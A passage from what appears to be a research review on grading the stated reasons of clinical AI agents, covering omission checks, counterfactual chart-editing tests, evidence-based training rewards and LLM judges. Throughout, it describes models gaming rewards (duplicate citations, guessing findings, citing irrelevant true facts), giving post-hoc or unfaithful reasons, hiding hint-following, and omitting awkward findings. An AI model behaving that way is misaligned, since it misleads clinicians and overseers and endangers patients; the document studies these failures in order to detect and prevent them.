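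The agent's omission of the 4.4 potassium result doesn't prove that it was wrong. The patient may have received insulin between the two tests, which lowers potassium for only a few hours. The grader should therefore show the agent the omitted result and ask it to account for it. An answer such as "The patient had insulin at 3 p.m." gives the grader a stated claim to check against the drug administration table. The agent should have to answer before it receives the reward, since otherwise it could leave out every awkward finding until asked.

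A grader shouldn't treat a contrary result as addressed just because the agent mentions it. An agent could write "potassium 5.8, then 4.4" in a list of results and still give high potassium as its reason. A check that only looks for the 4.4 would pass this, much as Fox and colleagues' pipeline passed notes that restated a fact in the wrong place. An agent could even defeat such a check by pasting in every result from the chart. The grader has to check whether the reason explains why the 4.4 doesn't change the decision. That takes more judgment than finding a number in a text, but it still concerns one named finding.

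Grading would be easier than in the studies because the list can be shorter. A reason only has to deal with what bears on one decision, while a clinical note should record everything important about a consultation. But grading would also be harder in some ways, since Fox and colleagues' notes had no structured tables and their omissions were single deletions. An agent in training could also gradually learn which omissions the grader tends to miss.

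### Which omissions should count

No reason can mention everything in a chart, so the grader needs a standard for importance, and models don't share one without instructions. When two models graded the importance of the same details without any, Fox and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.18, barely above chance. With a written rubric, two other models reached 0.66 on a larger set. The rubric's first test is whether the next clinician to read the note would plausibly do something different because of the error. For an exception claim, the equivalent test is whether a clinician who saw the omitted finding might no longer accept the departure, which is true of the repeat potassium but not of a normal sodium.

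A loose standard makes the grader flag too many sound notes. When the pipeline also flagged notes that were missing only a supporting fact, detection rose to 59%, but it flagged 36% of the clean notes. DeLucia and colleagues found that at least half of their judges' false alarms were about nonessential gaps. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed about what was missing only a quarter of the time. A grader of exceptions with this problem would reject a bad reason, but its feedback would direct the agent to fix the wrong thing.

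*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to limit how many omissions stay hidden from a reviewer. A judge scores each source sentence for its importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out, and CARE shows the reviewer the sentences that exceed a threshold on both scores. The researchers set the two thresholds together on labelled examples, so that on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions should stay hidden. Setting them one at a time would break this guarantee, because the second threshold can hide omissions that the first let through.

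On summaries of hospital stays, CARE found 89.5% of the omissions but had to show the reviewer 62% of the source sentences, or about 71 per document. Much of this reading was needed because GPT-5, which supplied the labels, had counted nearly half of all source sentences as important and missing. The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on the labels, so a hospital would first have to define which findings matter to which exception.

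An older method, *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), ties a fact's importance to a decision. A model lists the possible diagnoses for a patient and sorts the facts into those that support each one and those that count against it. A fact gets a high weight if it is critical overall or if no other fact provides the same evidence, while one of four facts that provide the same evidence can get a weight as low as a quarter. In the paper's example, a tired patient's trip to Vermont hardly matters unless someone suspects Lyme disease. Replacing the diagnoses with two options, "follow the guideline" and "depart from it", would give the list of findings for and against. The repeat potassium would get full weight because nothing else in the invented chart provides the same evidence.

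The grader's own list can be incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that models are much better at deciding whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the complete list. When models reviewed these lists, they detected a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. If the grader omits the repeat potassium from its list, a second model that reviews the list will probably miss it too.

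The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. The models were almost perfect when they wrote a rule for membership instead of the list itself, provided the task came with a simple rule to restate. Many parts of an exception claim have such a rule. For high potassium, it could be "every potassium result from the week before the decision", which a database query can apply. Clinicians could write these rules in advance for the common exceptions. A model would still have to list findings that appear only in free text, such as a note that the patient took lisinopril for years without trouble.

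If the reward and the penalty were both 1, the single prompt would deter an agent from selective citation, but the pipeline would not. The single prompt caught 59% of critical omissions, so an agent that left out a critical finding would score 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 on average. The pipeline caught 40%, so the agent would average 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. A developer using the pipeline could make that average negative by raising the penalty to just over 1.5. With that penalty, honest exceptions would still average about 0.93 at the 2.7% false-alarm rate from the constructed notes, but about 0.44 at the 22% rate from real notes. The developer would therefore have to measure false alarms on real exception claims before choosing a penalty.

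## Changing the facts to test the reason: clinical-trial matching

A reason can be true, complete and medically sound without having affected the decision. Suppose the agent withholds lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, from a patient over 80 and cites past angioedema, which an emergency note confirms. A grader that checks the chart would accept this reason. But the agent might withhold ACE inhibitors from nearly everyone over 80 and find a justification afterwards. It would then probably also withhold the drug from a patient over 80 who has never had angioedema.

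Searching the chart for the angioedema tests only whether the chart supports the agent's stated reason. To test faithfulness, a tester can remove the angioedema from a copy of the chart and run the agent again. If the agent was actually deciding by age, it would still withhold the drug.

### Supported reasons that make little difference

Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, measured both properties in one system. Their system, Cedar, uses the first 18 months of a young diabetes patient's records to predict outcomes at two years, such as high blood pressure. With each prediction it gives a table of the findings it relied on. A program compared 70,246 cited values with the charts, and only four failed to match. (The program allowed a difference of 0.5 or 5%, whichever was larger. That is loose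 for some tests, since a potassium of 5.3 reported as 5.8 would pass.)

The researchers then hid the cited findings one at a time in 110 records and ran the model again. On average, only 8% of the findings in type 2 diabetes and 5% in type 1 changed the predicted probability by 0.10 or more when hidden. When the researchers instead hid everything except the cited findings, the prediction changed by only 0.05 on average. Hiding the ten most important findings together changed it by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for ten findings chosen at random. The prediction did depend on the cited findings, but so many of them supported the same answer that almost none was necessary on its own.

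In tests on medical exam questions, removing a single concept or reasoning step also usually left the answer unchanged. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept in turn from the question and asked again, and the answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Its answer changed when the researchers deleted the heart defect, but not when they deleted the cleft palate and small jaw. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, removed the content of single reasoning steps from questions put to three commercial models, and about 10% of the removals changed the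 answer.

If removing a concept doesn't change the model's answer, the model may have cited it without relying on it, or the rest of the question may point to the same answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that removing one step at a time can't distinguish between these explanations. Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed the answer for 21% of concepts when the model had been right and 40% when it had been wrong. They suspect that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them later. But the same pattern would appear if right answers had more clues supporting them, because the remaining clues can still lead to the same answer after one is removed.

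Removing cited findings also can't expose influences that the model never mentions. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, such as "The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models followed it 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned it about half the time. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept tested, but the model's explanations never mentioned it.

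Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured how common such omissions are outside medicine. Eight models matched invented clients with financial advisors and named the three client details that mattered most. In 58% of responses, changing a detail the model hadn't named altered the choice of advisor more often than changing the weakest of the three it had named. A tester should therefore also change findings the agent didn't cite, such as the patient's age in the lisinopril case.

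### Edits that should and should not change the answer

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition that used both kinds of edit in a test called NLI4CT-P. Systems read part of a breast cancer trial report and a statement about it, then decided whether the report supported ("entailed") or contradicted the statement. The organizers turned 500 test statements into 5,000 edited ones and kept their methods secret until testing ended. For example, they changed "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days" to say two weeks in one version and three hours in another.

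They scored the systems with two formulas. Let *f* be 1 if the system answers "entailment" and 0 if it answers "contradiction", let *yᵢ* be an original statement, and let *xᵢ* be its edited version. The first formula covers edits that reversed the correct answer, and only where the system had been right about the original:

Faithfulness = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*yᵢ*) − *f*(*xᵢ*)|

The second covers edits that left the correct answer unchanged:

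Consistency = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − |*f*(*yᵢ*) − *f*(*xᵢ*)|)

The term between the bars is 1 when the system changes its answer and 0 when it doesn't. Faithfulness is therefore the share of answers that changed when they should have, and consistency is the share that stayed the same when they should have. A system that gives the same wrong answer twice still counts as consistent.

The 25 systems averaged 0.719 for faithfulness and 0.67 for consistency. The most faithful system, which used GPT-4 without further training, scored 0.95 and 0.78. One system built on BART, an older and smaller language model, scored 0.03 and 0.39. It kept its answer after 97% of the edits that reversed the correct answer, and changed it after 61% of the edits that left the correct answer the same. Its F1 score on the original statements was 0.66, but two systems with faithfulness scores of 0.50 and 0.59 had the same F1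 score, so the problem could not be detected from F1 alone.

"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning in this competition because the systems gave no reasons. The score measures whether an answer depends on the meaning of the text. An agent's decision must meet that condition before any stated reason can explain it.

The harmless edits are an important control. Bolla and colleagues had their models answer three rewordings of each question. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a cited concept did. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the rates were 30% for rewording and 28% for deletion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns against treating a single run as definitive, because a model's output varies between runs.

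In the lisinopril case, a tester could run the agent several times each on the original chart, a copy that says "dry cough" instead of "cough", and a copy without the allergy entry. If the agent changed its decision in one run out of ten after the rewording and in eight out of ten after the deletion, the entry would account for most of the difference.

### How VERDICT derives a decision

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Researchers at Stanford University and three other institutions tried to build it so that its reasons always match its decisions. This task resembles judging an exception, because a finding in the record can rule out a patient who would otherwise be offered the trial.

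An LLM first translates the trial's criteria into separate conditions, such as a diagnosis, an age limit or a laboratory threshold, joined by "and", "or" and "not". An LLM then looks for each condition in the patient's record. VERDICT marks a condition "observed" if the record shows whether it is met. If the record has no information about the condition, a policy set in advance may supply a value, for instance by treating an unmentioned disease as absent, and VERDICT marks the condition "imputed". If no policy applies, the condition is "unresolved".

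A solver, an ordinary program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once, then makes the decision. The patient is eligible if the trial's criteria can all hold given the observed and imputed values. The solver may give unresolved conditions any values that would satisfy the criteria. In one case, VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man with a suspected blood clot in the lung as eligible, although his age was the only inclusion criterion that the record confirmed. It listed 12 items to check when he came in.

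To find out what would reverse a rejection, the solver keeps the trial's criteria fixed and lets the patient's values change, with a penalty of one point per change. The solution with the lowest total penalty is the smallest set of changes that would make the patient eligible. The researchers call these the pivotal conditions. For an eligible patient, the solver looks for the smallest set of changes that would break the criteria. An LLM then puts the result into words but can't alter the decision.

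The same method could apply to an invented rule for lisinopril:

withhold = *A* or *K*

Here *A* is past angioedema and *K* is a confirmed potassium above 6.0. If only *A* is true, removing it reverses the decision. If both are true, the smallest change that reverses the decision is to remove both, so the solver returns both. If the rule were "*A* and *K*", removing either would be enough, and the solver would return only one. The pivotal conditions therefore aren't always a complete list of what mattered.

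### Removing the stated obstacle

The researchers' test of a reason is the pivotal flip rate. For each case *j*, the system gives a decision *dⱼ* and its pivotal conditions. A tester edits the record so that those conditions no longer hold and gets a second decision, *dⱼ′*. The rate is

(number of cases where *dⱼ′* ≠ *dⱼ*) / (number of cases tested)

The test was run on VERDICT and several matchers that rely on a language model alone, using patients each system had judged ineligible. GPT-5 edited each patient's record to remove the obstacles the matcher had named, changing as little else as possible. A separate GPT-5 check discarded edits that missed the obstacle, created a new one or made the record incoherent. The same matcher then judged the edited record.

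| System | Edits that passed the check | Decision reversed | After clinician's correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSPM, GPT-4.1 | 417 | 26.6% | 24% (17–30%) |
| LLMMatch, GPT-4.1 | 464 | 48.9% | 51% (40–68%) |
| LLMMatch, asked to list every change needed | 807 | 57.7% | 56% (44–67%) |
| Step-by-step matcher, GPT-5 | 602 | 59.5% | 67% (56–84%) |
| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 599 | 61.1% | 55% (41–61%) |
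| Step-by-step matcher, GPT-4.1 | 866 | 65.0% | 73% (65–82%) |
| VERDICT, GPT-4.1 | 388 | 84.3% | 81% (56–95%) |

The language-model matchers reversed their decisions in 26.6% to 65.0% of these cases. In the rest, they still rejected the patient even though the obstacle in their stated reason was gone.

This doesn't prove the matchers made up their reasons. If a patient fails three criteria and the matcher names one, fixing only that one should leave the patient ineligible. The researchers therefore had LLMMatch list every change the patient would need to become eligible, but the rate rose only from 48.9% to 57.7%. Whatever the cause, the list failed to predict the matcher's behavior in about four cases out of ten.

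Missing information may explain part of ZSPM's low score. For this test, the matcher had to separate criteria that the record contradicted from those it lacked the information to settle, and GPT-5 was told to edit only the contradicted ones. If ZSPM had really rejected some patients because information was missing, those edits could not have changed those decisions.

A clinician reviewed 118 of the edits without knowing which system had produced the reasons, and judged about 80% of them valid. The last column corrects for the invalid edits. But the clinician accepted only 7 of 15 edits for VERDICT's cases, so its corrected rate is very uncertain, and its interval fully contains that of the best language-model matcher. VERDICT probably does better than most of the others, but its lead over that matcher isn't established.

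A reversal doesn't show that the reason was good, either. LLMMatch rejected a 10-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnea because the trial's criteria did not specifically include children. None of the criteria set an age limit, and the benchmark counted him as eligible. If LLMMatch had accepted him once his age was changed to 30, its reason would have passed the test.

### What the solver does and does not guarantee

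The pivotal flip rate is 100% by construction within VERDICT's logic, but it fell to 84.3% in practice because an LLM had to edit the record and another LLM step had to read the result. The solver can guarantee only that the decision follows from the conditions it receives.

The system's ordinary mistakes also came mostly from outside the solver. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT's answers differed from the official judgments on 59 of 363 patient–trial pairs in the TREC 2021 benchmark. In 31 of these, it had translated the criteria correctly but filled in missing information differently from the benchmark. Another 14 arose because the benchmark's standard for relevance was looser than strict eligibility. Translation errors, such as reading "or" as "and", caused another ten.

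When the chart has no information about a claimed exception, the policy would also determine whether a grader rejects the claim or asks for evidence. Clinicians have to choose the policy, which the solver then applies consistently.

Language models are less reliable at following such a policy. Even when the researchers gave two matchers the status of every condition and the value the policy assigned to it, the final decisions agreed with the policy only 71% to 81% of the time. An agent could therefore state the correct rule about missing information and then make a decision that violates it.

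Translation errors may be rarer, but a formal derivation can make them harder to notice. An LLM judge rated 94.3% of 348 translated criteria fully correct. In at least four of the 40 trials, however, the translation lost part of a numerical range, so that "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". The solver would then derive a valid proof that a 70-year-old met the age limit. If a rule to repeat the blood test for potassium values of 5.5 to 5.9 lost its upper limit, the system could treat a dangerous 6.8 as a reason only to repeat the test.

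### When either reason would be enough

If a patient has had angioedema on lisinopril and also has a confirmed potassium of 6.3, either finding is enough to withhold the drug, so removing only one should not change the decision. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) formalizes this problem, in which two facts each suffice for a conclusion and neither passes a test that removes only one.

The tester can separate the possibilities by running the agent on four versions of the chart:

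| Findings left in the chart | Agent that acts on either finding | Agent that acts only on angioedema | Agent that acts on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| Angioedema only | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| High potassium only | Withholds | Prescribes | Withholds |
| Neither | Prescribes | Prescribes | Withholds |

The last row identifies the agent whose stated reasons did not influence its decision. The third row distinguishes an agent that acts on either finding from one that cites the potassium but ignores it.

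The number of versions doubles with each added finding, so ten findings would need 1,024. The tester can instead use just two altered charts, one with all the cited findings removed and one with everything else hidden. Palacios and colleagues included the second in their tests. Pawar and colleagues treat necessity and sufficiency as separate properties. A finding is necessary if changing it changes the decision, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information preserves the decision. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) applies a similar idea to a trained model, which has to answer from the findings it cited, without access to the record.

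The choice matters most if developers reward the agent for passing the test. If they reward it for changing its decision after any single finding is removed, they would penalize the agent with two good reasons for withholding lisinopril. This training could also teach the agent to depend on one finding and ignore the rest, which would make its decisions more fragile.

### Editing a real chart

The patient records in VERDICT's tests were synthetic and very short, with a median of 440 characters in one collection and 854 in the other. Removing a fact from a hospital chart is much harder. Past angioedema, for example, could appear in the allergy list, an emergency note, a discharge letter and an order for adrenaline. If the tester missed one of these, the agent might find it and rightly keep its decision. Fox and colleagues often failed to remove a fact completely even from a single consultation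 note.

An edit can also make the chart implausible. If the tester deletes the angioedema but leaves the adrenaline and a night under observation, the agent may infer that something serious happened. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a change to a clinical case must be both small and realistic to be informative. The clinician who reviewed VERDICT's edited records found only 9 of the 15 coherent.

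The tester also has to decide what to put in a finding's place. If the tester deletes the potassium result, the agent may withhold lisinopril because it has no recent potassium, which is a different reason from high potassium. Replacing the 5.8 with 4.4 avoids this. Pawar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit on two models and found that substituting a contrasting value for the top-ranked client detail changed the recommendation 62% of the time, while blanking it out changed it 53% of the time. Flip rates from studies that edit records differently are therefore not directly comparable.

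Cost limits how often anyone can run the test. The VERDICT researchers made about 25,000 model calls to test seven system set-ups under three editing arrangements. A hospital could test a sample of exceptions whenever it adopted a new version of an agent, but testing every exception before acting on it would be slow and expensive.

Adding a finding is often easier than removing one, because the tester doesn't have to find every mention of it in the chart. If an agent says that past angioedema rules out lisinopril, it should stop proposing the drug when the tester adds a realistic account of angioedema to the chart of a patient who could otherwise take it. The VERDICT researchers left the corresponding test, which makes eligible patients ineligible, for later work. For a prescribing agent, adding a finding may be a more urgent test than removing one, since an agent that fails it would give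 the drug to someone whose airway could close.

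## Paying a model for findings that appear in the record: GLoC-EHR

Deleting findings from a chart and rerunning the agent takes many model calls per case, which is too slow for every attempt in a training run. Looking up whether a cited finding appears in the record takes much less computation. Chaiho Shin and Kwangsoo Kim of Seoul National University made that lookup part of a training reward in *GLoC-EHR* (October 2026). Their model predicts whether a hospital patient will die during the stay, stay longer than seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. It doesn't propose treatments or exceptions. The model lists the findings behind each yes-or-no answer and earns part of its reward for findings that the patient's record contains.

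The records come from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database used to test VeriFact. An encoder compresses the coded diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results into numbers. A small language model (Qwen3-1.7B) then gets, as numbers, a summary of the whole record and up to 64 individual events. It never gets the record as text, so it can't copy findings word for word.

The language model was first trained to imitate about 2,500 example responses from a much larger model. GLoC-EHR has to list its evidence before it answers, but the larger model was given each patient's outcome and wrote reasons to fit it. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the language model wrote four responses to each question and a program scored them.

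### The reward formula

The total reward for a response is

*R* = answer + 0.15 × evidence + 0.10 × format − length

The answer term is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The evidence and format terms range from −1 to 1. The length penalty starts at 768 tokens (word pieces) and never exceeds 0.1. A response that gives no valid answer, or that states the outcome as a known fact, gets −1.5, lower than any other possible score.

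Evidence can change the total reward by at most 0.3, while the answer changes it by 2, so a right answer with no evidence always scores higher than a wrong answer with perfect evidence. But the training compares the four responses to the same question and rescales the differences between their rewards. When all four give the same answer, the answer term cancels out, and the ranking of the responses depends on evidence, format and length.

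For a list of *m* items, the evidence term is

*S* = (1 / max(*m*, 4)) Σ *ξᵢ*

evidence = 2*S* − 1

The first time the response cites a supported finding, the credit *ξᵢ* is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of training records that contain the finding. Rare findings get more credit, so the model can't get full credit by listing routine tests that nearly every patient has. Repeats, unsupported items and details such as age or sex get no credit, and an empty list scores −1.

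Suppose a response lists four items:

| Item | Share of training records | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Supported finding | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Another supported finding | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Repeat of a finding already cited | – | 0 |
| Unsupported finding | – | 0 |

*S* is then 1.35 / 4 = 0.3375, and the evidence term is 2 × 0.3375 − 1 = −0.325. After weighting, the evidence term lowers the total by about 0.05.

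The unsupported item does not lower *S* here. If the model left out both that item and the repeat, the program would still divide by four and *S* would stay the same. In a list of more than four items, an unsupported item does lower *S*, but only by increasing the divisor. A fifth item without support would bring *S* down to 0.27.

A model can therefore raise its expected *S* by guessing. In a list of four or more items, adding one raises the expected *S* if its credit multiplied by the chance that the record supports it is greater than the current *S*. When *S* is 0.42, about the trained model's average, guessing a finding with a credit of 0.98 raises the expected *S* if the guess has more than a 43% chance of being right. A reward for exception claims would need a separate penalty for unsupported items, because a clinician could act on a guess.

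Shin and Kim added two parts of the formula after the model exploited simpler versions in development runs. When every supported item earned credit, responses with ten or more duplicates averaged a total reward of 0.63, against 0.15 for those with fewer than three. Shin and Kim therefore gave repeats no credit. When the program divided by the number of items alone, the model shortened its lists so much that it also cited fewer distinct findings, so they set the minimum divisor at four.

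### True findings that don't matter

The evidence formula doesn't measure relevance. In an invented example, a model lists four true findings that have no bearing on the question, such as an old wrist fracture, and each appears in 2% of training records. *S* is 0.98 and the evidence term is 0.96, close to the maximum. If the model instead listed four relevant findings that each appear in half of the records, *S* would be 0.5 and the evidence term would be 0. An agent that withheld lisinopril could therefore earn nearly full evidence credit without citing anything about lisinopril.

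A second training signal, the evidence-sufficiency loss, partly counters this. For up to two of the four responses, the training program removes the model's reasoning, leaving only the question and the list of findings. It also switches off the model's access to the record, then measures how much probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is high when that probability is low. A list of old fractures gives the model little evidence for the answer, so the loss will usually stay high. The program removes the reasoning because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by writing its conclusion there.

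The remedy affects the choice of findings only indirectly, through the weights that this choice shares with predicting the outcome. Its loss applies to a list that the model has already written, and trains the model to predict the outcome from such lists. The irrelevant list still scores 0.96. Shin and Kim considered making sufficiency part of the reward, but based on their logged responses, they expected this to favor shorter lists whenever the right answer was "no", which was the case for about 72% of the questions.

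Even a sufficient list of findings may not justify a decision. An order for a walking frame might help predict that doctors will withhold a drug from a frail patient, but the order isn't a reason to withhold the drug.

### How the program matches words

No language model takes part in deciding whether an item is supported. The program reduces the item and each event's description to their content words and gives each word a weight, which is higher for words that are rare in the system's 20,561 event descriptions. The overlap between an item and an event is

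2 × (weight of shared words) / (weight of the item's words + weight of the event's words)

The record supports the item if the overlap is at least 0.55 and the event's description contains every uncommon word in the item. It also supports the item if all the words of either text appear in the other, whatever the overlap. In both cases, the event must match any direction the item gives, such as "high" or "low", and the item and event must agree on negation and on whether the finding concerns a relative.

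The rule about uncommon words prevents some bad matches. "Acute on chronic renal failure" and "acute on chronic heart failure" share three of their four content words, so their overlap would be 6/8, or 0.75, if every word had equal weight. The program rejects the match because "renal" is missing from the second phrase. But the same rule makes it reject "kidney failure" when the record has a renal-failure event. VeriFact's search by meaning, or the standard codes in DOSSIER, could match the two terms.

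The program also accepts claims that are too vague. For example, "sodium" alone gets full credit for an event recorded as low sodium, even though the low result is the reason to cite it.

The published rules allow two further errors, which would matter more for exception claims. The program ignores anything that begins with a digit, so it treats "potassium 5.8" as "potassium" and accepts it if the record has any potassium result, including 4.4. It also matches an item to a recorded event if the item contains all of the event's words. It would therefore accept "angioedema caused by lisinopril" if the record listed only "angioedema", even if a food allergy had caused the swelling. An agent in training could learn to add whatever cause it needed to a real diagnosis.

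### What the training changed

Shin and Kim compared the full system with a version without the evidence reward or the sufficiency loss. Accuracy here means AUROC averaged over the three questions. AUROC is the probability of ranking a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't.

| Training | Unsupported items | Distinct supported findings per response | AUROC | AUROC from the list alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
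| Imitation only | 58% | 3.9 | 0.658 | 0.690 |
| Reinforcement learning without the evidence terms | 58% | 3.7 | 0.867 | 0.707 |
| Full system | 44% | 4.2 | 0.866 | 0.755 |

The evidence terms cut unsupported items from 58% to 44% with no detectable change in accuracy. The full system wrote shorter lists than the model trained by imitation alone (7.8 items instead of 10.1) but cited more distinct supported findings. The comparison removed both evidence terms together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The last column also favors the full system, because only that system was trained to answer from its list.

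The improvement doesn't seem to come only from loose matches such as "sodium" alone. When Shin and Kim rescored the responses with a threshold of 0.85 for every match, the full system still cited 2.7 distinct supported findings per response, compared with 2.2 without the evidence terms.

Still, 44% is a high rate of unsupported evidence. Some of those items must be paraphrases that the program wrongly rejected, but no clinician reviewed them, so nobody knows how many. The result also comes from a single training run on one health system's data.

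A model can cite the chart accurately and still predict badly. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model without this training, read the same records as text and could repeat lines from them. Only 6% of the evidence items it cited were unsupported, but its AUROC was 0.549, barely above chance. If scored only by the evidence formula, Llama would have averaged about 0.5 and GLoC-EHR about −0.15.

Evidence that the record supports can also mislead a specialist. Palacios and colleagues' diabetes system, Cedar, almost never misquoted a chart. The researchers asked two pediatric endocrinologists to make predictions using only Cedar's cited findings and reasoning. They deliberately included many cases that Cedar had gotten wrong, 31 of the 63. At least one specialist made the same wrong prediction in 29 of those 31, and both did in 24. A grader that saw only the cited evidence would probably miss most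 of these errors too.

### Hiding the cited events

To find out whether the cited findings affected the answer, Shin and Kim ran a version of the removal test on 2,062 cases. After the model wrote a complete response, they hid the individual events behind its cited findings, about three findings per case, and had it write a new response from scratch. As a control, they hid the same number of uncited events that were about as common as the cited ones.

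Hiding cited events changed the answer in 0.9% of cases, and hiding uncited ones changed it in 1.1%. The average change in the predicted probability was 0.013 for both. In an early sample of 500 readmission cases, hiding cited events appeared to reduce accuracy slightly more than hiding uncited ones, but the difference disappeared in 1,000 further cases.

The test therefore provides no evidence that the answers depended more on the cited findings than on others. The model may still have used them, because the summary of the whole record remained available and could carry the same information. When the events behind cited findings were hidden, the model cited 86% of those findings again, compared with 88% in the control. Other events could also have pointed to the same answer. Cedar's predictions did depend more on its main citations than on random findings, though that test hid up to ten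 findings at once.

The evidence reward used in training never checks whether the cited evidence led to the agent's decision. An agent that decides based on the patient's age but cites a documented angioedema would earn the same evidence reward as one that decides because of the angioedema.

### Making the answer's reward depend on the evidence

GLoC-EHR's model gets full credit for a right answer even if it invents every finding. By contrast, the model in *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gets the point for a right answer only if the passages it cites for each claim support that claim. This model answers medical exam questions by searching guidelines, drug information and research abstracts. A separate model estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim, and the answer gets no point if that probability is 0.7 or below for any claim.

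| Reward | Claims uncited or unsupported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 16.5% | 69.6% |
| Right answers only | 31.8% | 74.6% |
| Answers plus a separate score for support | 12.8% | 75.0% |
| Answers count only if every claim is supported | 4.7% | 75.1% |

Rewarding only correct answers nearly doubled the share of bad citations, while accuracy rose by five points. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations that didn't support its claims. Making credit for an answer conditional on its citations reduced that share much more than adding a separate score for citations did.

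The conditional reward also seems to have made the model rely more on what it retrieved. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell by 17 points, compared with 5 for the model rewarded only for right answers. The paper still says that its method can enforce only support, not causal faithfulness. The evidence was published literature, which is usually written more clearly than a patient's chart.

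The grader's mistakes matter more under this design. If GLoC-EHR's word matcher were the checker, a model that wrote "kidney failure" where the record says "renal failure" would lose all credit for a right answer. Few responses would pass, so training would have very little to reinforce. If each of eight items independently had a 56% chance of support, about one response in a hundred would have a fully supported list. MedAgent-R1 avoided this problem by first imitating examples that had passed a check for both correctness and support.

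### A judge that reads the reasoning

A word matcher can't tell whether a finding supports a decision, but an LLM judge can try. In Chen and colleagues' colon cancer planner from San Francisco, the judge that compares each exchange with the oncologist's documented decision is GPT-5.2. The reward combines its three scores, each out of five, with two penalties:

(information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 for a format error − 0.4 for giving no recommendation

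The reasoning score is 1 if the gathered facts don't support the treatment. It is 5 if the agent uses every critical fact and explains why it chose or ruled out the alternatives. The old wrist fracture that earned nearly full credit under GLoC-EHR's formula should earn little under this score.

The judge's instructions also come close to a rule for exceptions. A different but clinically equivalent regimen should score slightly lower than the oncologist's own, unless the agent clearly justifies its choice with the patient's facts. This rewards a justified departure, though from one oncologist's decision rather than from a guideline.

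Training raised the small model's average reward from 0.34 to 0.61, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.2 acting as the agent. Of the three scores, treatment improved the most. Four oncologists then worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules:

| Agent | Overall reward | Treatment (0–5) | Reasoning (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.60 | 3.38 | 2.80 |
| Oncologists | 0.57 | 2.91 | 2.68 |
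| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

These results don't establish that the models reason better than oncologists. GPT-5.2 extracted the reference answers from the notes, judged the training runs and the final test, and was itself one of the models tested. It may give higher scores to reasons written in its own style, and the trained model may have learned to write what GPT-5.2 scores highly. The oncologists' treatment score of 2.91 also suggests how far one specialist's choice can differ from another's. A sound exception could lose points just because the patient's own oncologist had decided differently.

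Lyu and colleagues relied on oncologists to rate their colorectal planner in its final test. The oncologists rated its plans as more complete than their colleagues' plans (3.91 against 3.52 out of 5), but none of the five rating scales specifically measured whether the patient's chart supported the stated reasons.

The San Francisco training environment would also need changes before it could train an agent to make exception claims. When the agent searches for a fact that is missing from the record, the retrieval program returns the closest entry instead of reporting that there is none. An agent that searched for past angioedema might receive an entry about something else, with no indication that the record doesn't mention angioedema.

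The information score penalizes further questions once the agent has enough facts to decide. This saves time, and under one of the two training methods the model's questions fell from nine per case to about four. But an agent that has found a potassium of 5.8 may treat that as enough to withhold lisinopril, and the penalty discourages it from looking for the repeat test.

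## When training exploits the grader: medical rubric rewards

The judge in the colon cancer planner gave three broad scores. For open-ended medical questions, developers often use a longer checklist, called a rubric, with separate criteria for each question. For a question about a feverish baby, the criteria might include asking the baby's age and saying when to call an ambulance. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share it meets, with important criteria weighted more heavily. A rubric can also list things the answer should avoid.

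The training runs in the studies below are the most direct evidence of what happens when a model trains against an LLM judge for hundreds of steps, although the models answered general health or science questions and had no patient chart.

### Why an accurate judge can fail during training

Developers usually test a grader on ordinary answers, but training reinforces whichever answers score highest, including those the grader passed by mistake. Suppose an agent writes 100 justifications for an exception and only ten are valid. If the grader accepts those ten and nine of the other 90, it is right about 91 of the 100, but nine of the 19 it rewards are invalid. Training makes both kinds more common. If invalid justifications are easier to write, they will spread faster, and the grader's accuracy will fall even though the grader hasn't changed.

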